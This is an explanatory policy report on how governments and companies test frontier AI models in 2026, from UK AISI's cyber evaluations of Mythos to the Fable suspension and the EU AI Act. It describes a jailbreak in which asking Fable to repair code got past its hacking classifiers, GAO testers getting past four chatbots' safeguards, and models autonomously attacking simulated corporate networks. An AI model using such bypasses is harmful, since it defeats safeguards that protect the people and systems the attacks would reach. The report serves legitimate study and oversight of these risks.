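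The low scores partly reflect the standard, which Stelling and colleagues deliberately made ambitious. Aviation, for instance, has had decades of accidents to learn from. The bottom row is therefore the more telling comparison. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, even though other industries have already worked out what to do there. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

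Some of the gaps directly affect testing. No company scored above 10% on having a process to look for kinds of danger it had not already listed, and screening cannot detect a danger that no test covers. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, a company can look at the test results first and then decide that its safeguards are sufficient.

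The grades measure companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a company can score well on firm promises it ignores, or badly because its framework is vague even though its staff are careful. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it graded, G42's, which came third. The highest score went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force and was the last version before the company dropped the pledge.

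### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies announced an accord meant to make such promises more dependable without a new law. NDTV Profit listed the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists four commitments. Each company must have "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and must give an internal team the power to ensure that these controls work. It must hire an outside auditor to assess whether it has done both, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

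These commitments concern how a company manages its models. They do not set a capability threshold or specify any test a model must pass. The auditor performs something close to a compliance audit, which a company with weak controls can pass unless the auditor interprets "robust" strictly.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force of its own, but its supporters argue that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, could treat a broken public promise as deception. By their reasoning, a company is free not to sign, but once it tells the public that an auditor checks its controls, it can be punished if none does. Cato likes this combination because companies can change their methods as models change and choose an auditor without the government having to license one. The audit might also expose a faulty process before anyone is hurt.

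The argument is plausible for a promise that is easy to check, such as hiring an auditor or setting up a committee. It is much weaker for the most important promise, to have "robust" controls, because the FTC would have to show that a company's controls were not robust, and Cato points out that nobody has said which agency or document would decide that. Letting companies choose their auditors also makes the auditors less independent. Developers that never signed the accord are not bound by its promises, although a court might eventually treat it as the standard of care for the whole industry.

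Cato worries most that the accord puts no limits on the government. The accord does not specify whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, or whether the penalties would stop at fines. Officials could use other powers to keep a model off the market, and Cato cites the export controls the government had already used against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

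## Voluntary testing by governments in Britain and the United States

Some governments test frontier models before release, if the developer agrees. Britain does this through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which it set up in 2023. The United States does it through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Developers pay the auditors in the White House accord but not these government testers, who still rely on developers for access to the models.

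### How the testers get a model

OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI unreleased models since 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. The agreements are voluntary commitments, not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models never released to the public. Its evaluators look for dangers to national security, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that people would struggle to control. Developers often provide a version with weaker safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

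The UK AI Security Institute has described its methods in more detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the institute changed its name in February 2025. The paper covers tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous agents, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as manipulation. To test these properly, the institute wanted a version of the model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It also wanted to talk to the developer's own testers and see their results. It did not want the developer to log its questions, because that could spoil the tests.

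The institute planned to spend more time on the models that worried it most. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they suggested a relevant advance over earlier models in a dangerous field, staff would spend another week or two working with the model by hand. A large jump would justify several weeks of expert red-teaming, and perhaps trials comparing people with and without access to the model. This timetable was the institute's ideal, and companies had not agreed to it. Like the companies' own screening, it relies on the automated tests, and the institute listed how well they can substitute for the more intensive ones as an open scientific question.

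To save time, staff write and review the tests and a draft of the report before the model arrives. The institute also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the one the developer will release, but had not worked out how similar the two must be.

UK AISI reports its findings to the developer before release and publishes some of them. When it wrote *Early lessons*, it was still deciding how to tell developers about findings related to national security. It also thought the science was too new for an evaluation to certify that a model was safe. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

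The White House removed CAISI's director after four days in April 2026, and his replacement left within months. The government has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, by November the office had stopped publishing its regular safety assessments and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The article puts the office's annual allocation at $10 million, much less than its British counterpart receives.

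### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute's best-known evaluation is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which tested the model that Anthropic withheld from the general public in April 2026. The institute began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025. But each exercise tests skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion may involve dozens of steps across many machines.

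The institute had therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It gave Mythos ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was the first model to finish, doing so in three of the ten attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

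A success rate of three in ten may sound low, but software can try again. If each attempt had a 30% chance and did not affect the others, someone who made three attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66.$$

On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had also told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

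In other respects the test may have understated the danger. Mythos was still improving as it approached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further. Mythos failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents a site with industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the site's ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

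In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

The rise from three to six could be luck. If a model's true success rate were a constant 45%, two batches of ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed it before. The institute pointed out that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. This is a problem for schemes that test a model only once before release or test a proxy, because officials may examine a weaker version than customers get.

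The May report also estimated how quickly these abilities were growing. The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is hard to tell by how much because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or longer. Mythos completed all six every time, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate this length. It is now building harder simulations with active defences, so a law that named the older tests would already be out of date.

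### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Mythos also changed the debate in Washington. An early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made government review compulsory, and a later one asked for 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. President Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text, and Section 3 deals with frontier models.

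Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

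In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power grid operators. The company and the government choose those partners together. Access comes with conditions to protect the company's trade secrets and guard against leaks.

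The 30-day maximum applies before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. A developer that starts with a few partners may therefore give the government much longer to study a model before its public release. Even so, the most intensive tests in UK AISI's plan would take several weeks and could use up most of the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks and noted that the order provides no new money.

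The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered model, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if a covered model proves dangerous. The government learns about it early and can strengthen its own systems, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

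Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. Officials therefore can't use Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but the disclaimer doesn't limit their powers under other laws. In the same month, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

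### The unpublished framework

Officials met the deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests were voluntary and measured the models' offensive cyber abilities, which the order had already made clear. The White House still had not released the text on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

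Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records and sued to get them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government handed over 132 pages with nearly all the substance blacked out. The first page showed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, were involved. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, described the framework as a way to decide which models companies can release. The order doesn't give officials that power, but outsiders can't check how the framework works in practice.

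Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes this to Politico and quotes a senior official, who called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. If the American official was right, the US government was routinely reviewing new frontier models by September, but the quoted remarks don't tie those reviews to the August framework.

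UK AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in a month. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

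Britain's access therefore depends on Washington's goodwill as well as the companies'. The American government may have a sound reason to go first, since it wants to secure its own systems before more people have a powerful hacking tool. But the public loses information if the delay leaves UK AISI no time to test before release, because UK AISI published its attempts, budgets and doubts about Mythos, while the American framework is secret.

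### Could the president have required it?

A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that existing law supports only a voluntary scheme. Dean Ball is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas. They considered three statutes the president might use and quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject the stretched interpretation needed to review American companies' models under either.

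Ball and Frazier take the Defense Production Act of 1950 more seriously, because President Biden relied on it in 2023 to make developers report their test results. One part of the act lets a president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. They doubt that it covers the vetting of a commercial model with little connection to a specific defence effort. Another part offers loans and grants for producing critical goods, which are incentives rather than commands. A third lets the government collect information from companies, including by inspecting their books, records and property. They regard this as a supporting power, meant for purposes such as finding weak points in military supply chains, and think that compelled disclosure of a model doesn't clearly fall within it.

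Ball and Frazier's argument is stronger against compulsory testing than against compulsory reporting. Biden's order demanded companies' test results, which are much more like company records than the models themselves are. Even if read broadly, the inspection power would not obviously let officials make a company delay a release until they had finished testing. Ball and Frazier call their review preliminary, and it covers only what a president can do alone. Congress could pass a new law, and several proposals would make CAISI's tests compulsory.

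They propose instead that developers give CAISI each model with important new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber danger, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. CISA's director could then draw on an existing federal fund to help states, towns and companies find and fix their weaknesses. The release would go ahead, but the people most likely to be harmed by it would be warned.

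This plan has its own legal difficulty, because CISA's director can release the additional help only after finding that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a strong hacking model would probably count as a significant incident. But a test shows what a model can do, not who will use it or against whom, so a cautious director might hesitate to call the danger specific. Two weeks is also a short time for a small town to repair its systems, even with federal money.

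Ball and Frazier think companies would agree to testing because they would fear blame if they skipped it and an attack followed. They imagine a company releasing a hacking model days before an election and then being accused of corrupting the result. They also expect companies to cooperate to avoid stricter rules. But if the president can't legally make testing compulsory, the threat of stricter rules has to come from Congress, and The Next Web points out that the administration's preference for light regulation makes the threat less credible.

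### Refusal, and pressure not to refuse

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can legally release the model without submitting it for testing. CAISI has no power to demand documents, seek a court order or delay a release. The danger is greatest with reckless developers, because the companies most willing to submit a model are likely to be those that already test carefully. The five companies with agreements in May accounted for most frontier development, but Meta was not among them. A developer can also sign an agreement while its models are harmless and withdraw when it develops a dangerous one.

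Defenders of the voluntary approach can answer that refusing would seriously harm a company. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes an order that stops short of compulsory approval but seems intended to produce a similar result. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* questions how voluntary the arrangement is, given the government's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it.

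Such pressure worries people who otherwise favour light regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that giving officials a say in who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in dispute with the administration. The government can therefore lack the power to stop a dangerous release but still be able to punish a company for unrelated reasons. A statute could help with both problems by letting officials block releases on specified grounds and giving companies a right of appeal. OpenAI responded to the order by calling for mandatory testing by CAISI. The Decoder observes that such tests would also favour large, well-funded companies.

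Once a model is public, the government can test it without the developer's permission. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The office acknowledged that it had run too few trials for the results to be statistically significant. Such tests also find weaknesses only after the public has had the model for some time.

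### Who should set and apply a secret threshold

Test questions, like detailed results, can reasonably be kept secret because they could help attackers or spoil later tests. Scale AI, a company that built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, kept its data private to avoid spoiling later tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale still reported that it had tried the benchmark's 600 questions on about 30 models and that the best models answered about 67% of them correctly. It also reported that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

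Executive Order 14409 keeps both the questions and the threshold secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the government has set the threshold sensibly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital or bank that officials turned away could not show that it had qualified.

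Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer at Protect Democracy, argues more broadly that rules known only to a few powerful officials and companies invite corruption as well as avoidable errors. The government could reply that publishing a threshold would reveal to adversaries which abilities worry it. That might justify withholding an exact score, but it is a poor reason to hide who decides, how a developer can challenge a decision, or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

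The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already do classified work, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision. The federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

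The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department pays for these centres and also oversees the NSA, whose standard the centres would be checking. The assessors could probably catch a badly designed test, but they might be slower to complain if officials used the threshold to punish a company. Publishing their general findings, with the test questions removed, would make such complaints harder to suppress.

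The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. That reasonably addresses the expense but is less convincing about the delay. If the government has at most 30 days with a model, a week spent on an outside assessment leaves a week less for its own tests, unless the two run in parallel. The assessors could avoid some of the delay by checking the benchmark and threshold before any model arrives, much as UK AISI has its tests reviewed in advance. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would cost very little and need not delay any model.

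## The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any authority to license AI models. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence from Anthropic. The company withdrew two new models from all customers that night. Fable 5, the one meant for the general public, returned 19 days later.

### From release to shutdown and back

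Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

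Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials knew of the planned release and did not object.

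Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Fable refused to review some code for security problems, but when the researchers asked it to repair the code, it found the flaws in order to fix them. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) gives a fuller account. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

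Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune (2026)).

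The written directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10pm it had cut off everyone.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change".

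### The legal basis

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg later published the letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

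Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. This fear does not explain why the order also covered British bank staff and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's replies. The Harvard essay notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt finished software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards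 from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible, partly because some replies, such as those that enable a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. He wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which turned out to restrict the models themselves rather than particular replies. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered it. Those who doubt the government's authority seem to have the better case. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

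### OpenAI's turn

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had asked it to start with a limited release and knew who the partners were. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared a wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and the model became generally available on 9 July.

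Quartz (2026) reported that officials were interested in the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and that the restriction went beyond the voluntary framework in the June order. OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest route to a full release but objected to making it the long-term default, and wanted a "repeatable process" instead (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* notes that there were still no binding standards for such releases when the administration cleared the model.

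The OpenAI case weakens the theory that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic. The theory had some basis. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the export order, and an unnamed source complained that the outside expert Anthropic had consulted was a "radical Democrat". But OpenAI had no such quarrel with the administration and still had to wait 13 days. The administration did treat OpenAI much more gently, making a request before its launch rather than issuing an order afterward, as it had with Anthropic.

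### How safe is safe enough?

The government never published the standard that Fable had failed, and officials described it in different ways. Sacks said publicly that Anthropic had to fix one known bypass or withdraw the model. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Another official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. A developer may be able to fix one bypass in days, but it can't promise that nobody will find another, and it can't control how quickly the government secures its computers.

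Anthropic replied that no developer can currently stop every jailbreak, and that requiring this would halt almost all new releases. It had expected people to find narrow jailbreaks. It aimed to make universal ones very hard to find and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It kept customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, the expert Anthropic had consulted, argued that nobody could meaningfully fix Amazon's bypass and that trying would make the model worse for defenders, who need to ask an AI to repair their code.

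Some arithmetic shows why a standard of zero failures is so hard to meet. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and above 99% after 500. With a safeguard that blocks 99.99%, the chance still reaches 63% after 10,000 attempts. To keep the chance of even one failure in a million attempts below 1%, the safeguard could fail only about once in 100 million attempts. Testers would need roughly 300 million attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that it was that good. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers can share a method that works and a developer can close suspicious accounts, but no developer of a popular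 model could promise zero failures or prove that it had achieved this.

A risk-proportionate standard also accounts for how much damage each failure does. If $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ the chance that each one succeeds, and $h$ the average harm a success adds beyond what the attacker could have done anyway, the expected added harm is $N \times p \times h$.

In a hypothetical comparison, two safeguards each face 10,000 attempts. The safeguard on a coding assistant fails once in 100 attempts, but other models already give the same help, so each failure adds only $100 of harm. The expected harm from its 100 failures is $10,000. The safeguard on an expert hacking model fails once in 100,000 attempts, but each failure enables an attack that costs a bank $50 million. With 0.1 expected failures, the expected harm is $5 million. The hacking model's safeguard fails a thousand times less often,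 yet the expected harm is 500 times greater. A zero-failure rule would reject both models, while a risk-proportionate rule could allow the coding assistant and hold back the hacking model.

The evidence suggests that Amazon's bypass added little harm. Many less capable models found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it had asked Moussouris to review Amazon's report, but the open letter also argued that other models could do similar work. Sacks claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, but the government has not published evidence for this.

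For some dangers, though, officials would be right to tolerate almost no failures. If one universal jailbreak could expose the full hacking ability of Mythos, and whoever found it could post it online for others to copy, even a very low failure rate might be too high. The sensible response would then be to withhold the model from the public, as Anthropic had done with Mythos itself.

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, so the settlement did not require zero failures. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Moussouris was too pessimistic about a fix but right about its drawback, since the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

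Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could obtain the method. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure, and high on the last because newspapers had described it. Anthropic has not yet explained how to combine the scores. The first measure compares each jailbreak with existing tools, and every new model raises that baseline, so small increases in what attackers can do could add up to a large one without any single jailbreak scoring high.

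### An emergency power without a statute

The best defence of the government is that it acted quickly on a danger it could not yet measure. Anthropic had described models of the Mythos class as too dangerous for general release, so officials had good reason to take any way past Fable's safeguards seriously. On the first day they could not be sure that the bypass would expose only minor flaws. The June order gave them no power to stop a release, and Anthropic would not pause voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic may well have been right about this bypass, but thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2*, a blog post critical of the order, warns that a company will probably one day insist that all is well and be badly wrong.

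That is a strong argument for an emergency power, but a weaker one for using export law. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still sold Fable to every American. The order also shut out foreign engineers who could have helped fix the problem, as well as allies. The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

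The process was also unpredictable. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). He said the letter rested on the government's assessment of the risks, but the government had not published one. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating daily with the officials who had restricted them, with no published test to pass.

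The suspension made testing less voluntary for other developers. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. The threat makes developers less likely to refuse testing, but it also gives officials leverage with few stated limits. Because its legal basis is weak, a company that sued might win, and the government could then lack a usable power when the danger was real.

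Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Congress could authorize emergency orders with time limits and court review, as the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, proposes. In this case, a pause of a few days would have given CAISI time to try Amazon's technique on other models and see whether Fable could do anything they couldn't.

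## The European Union's duty to evaluate the largest models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. It also lets officials take a dangerous model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

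### The two tiers

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must record certain information for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have further duties. They must evaluate these models, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The European Commission says these duties apply to only a small number of developers.

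The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4 and a tenth of the threshold American officials chose in 2023. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Developers plan their computation in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. For example, a company that used its computation inefficiently might show that its model scored far below the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

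More developers are likely to want this exception as training runs grow. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed testing rules say they wrote them for about 5 to 15 companies. But they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They ask the Commission for a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption, and point out that the Commission can also change the threshold.

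### From training to release

The detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

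A signatory must assess four dangers for every model with systemic risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of important decision-makers

It must also look for other dangers. For each of the four, it has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards that each level would need. This is stricter than some companies' own frameworks, such as Anthropic's, which has no threshold for hacking.

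AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that companies will have to decide in advance what level of risk they would find unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. That is an improvement, since Stelling and colleagues found that companies had barely defined how much risk they would accept. But the companies still choose the levels themselves.

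Signatories begin testing during development, running lighter tests, which can be automated, at set points that they choose and justify. The Code suggests basing these points on time, computation, the stage of development, or who has access to the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write. The developer would test the model each time effective compute doubled and after each later phase of training, as well as before giving it new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for important work inside the company. A worrying result at any of these points can lead to a broader assessment.

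Before releasing a model, the developer must do a full assessment. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risks aren't acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a real attacker could, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is nearly all of the 30 days that the American order allows.

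Outside evaluators must also test the model. They must be financially independent of the developer, so a firm that gets most of its income from the developer would seem not to qualify. A developer may go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found none who were qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This exception is hard to avoid while evaluators are so scarce, but it gives developers a reason not to search very hard. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should therefore check how the developer searched.

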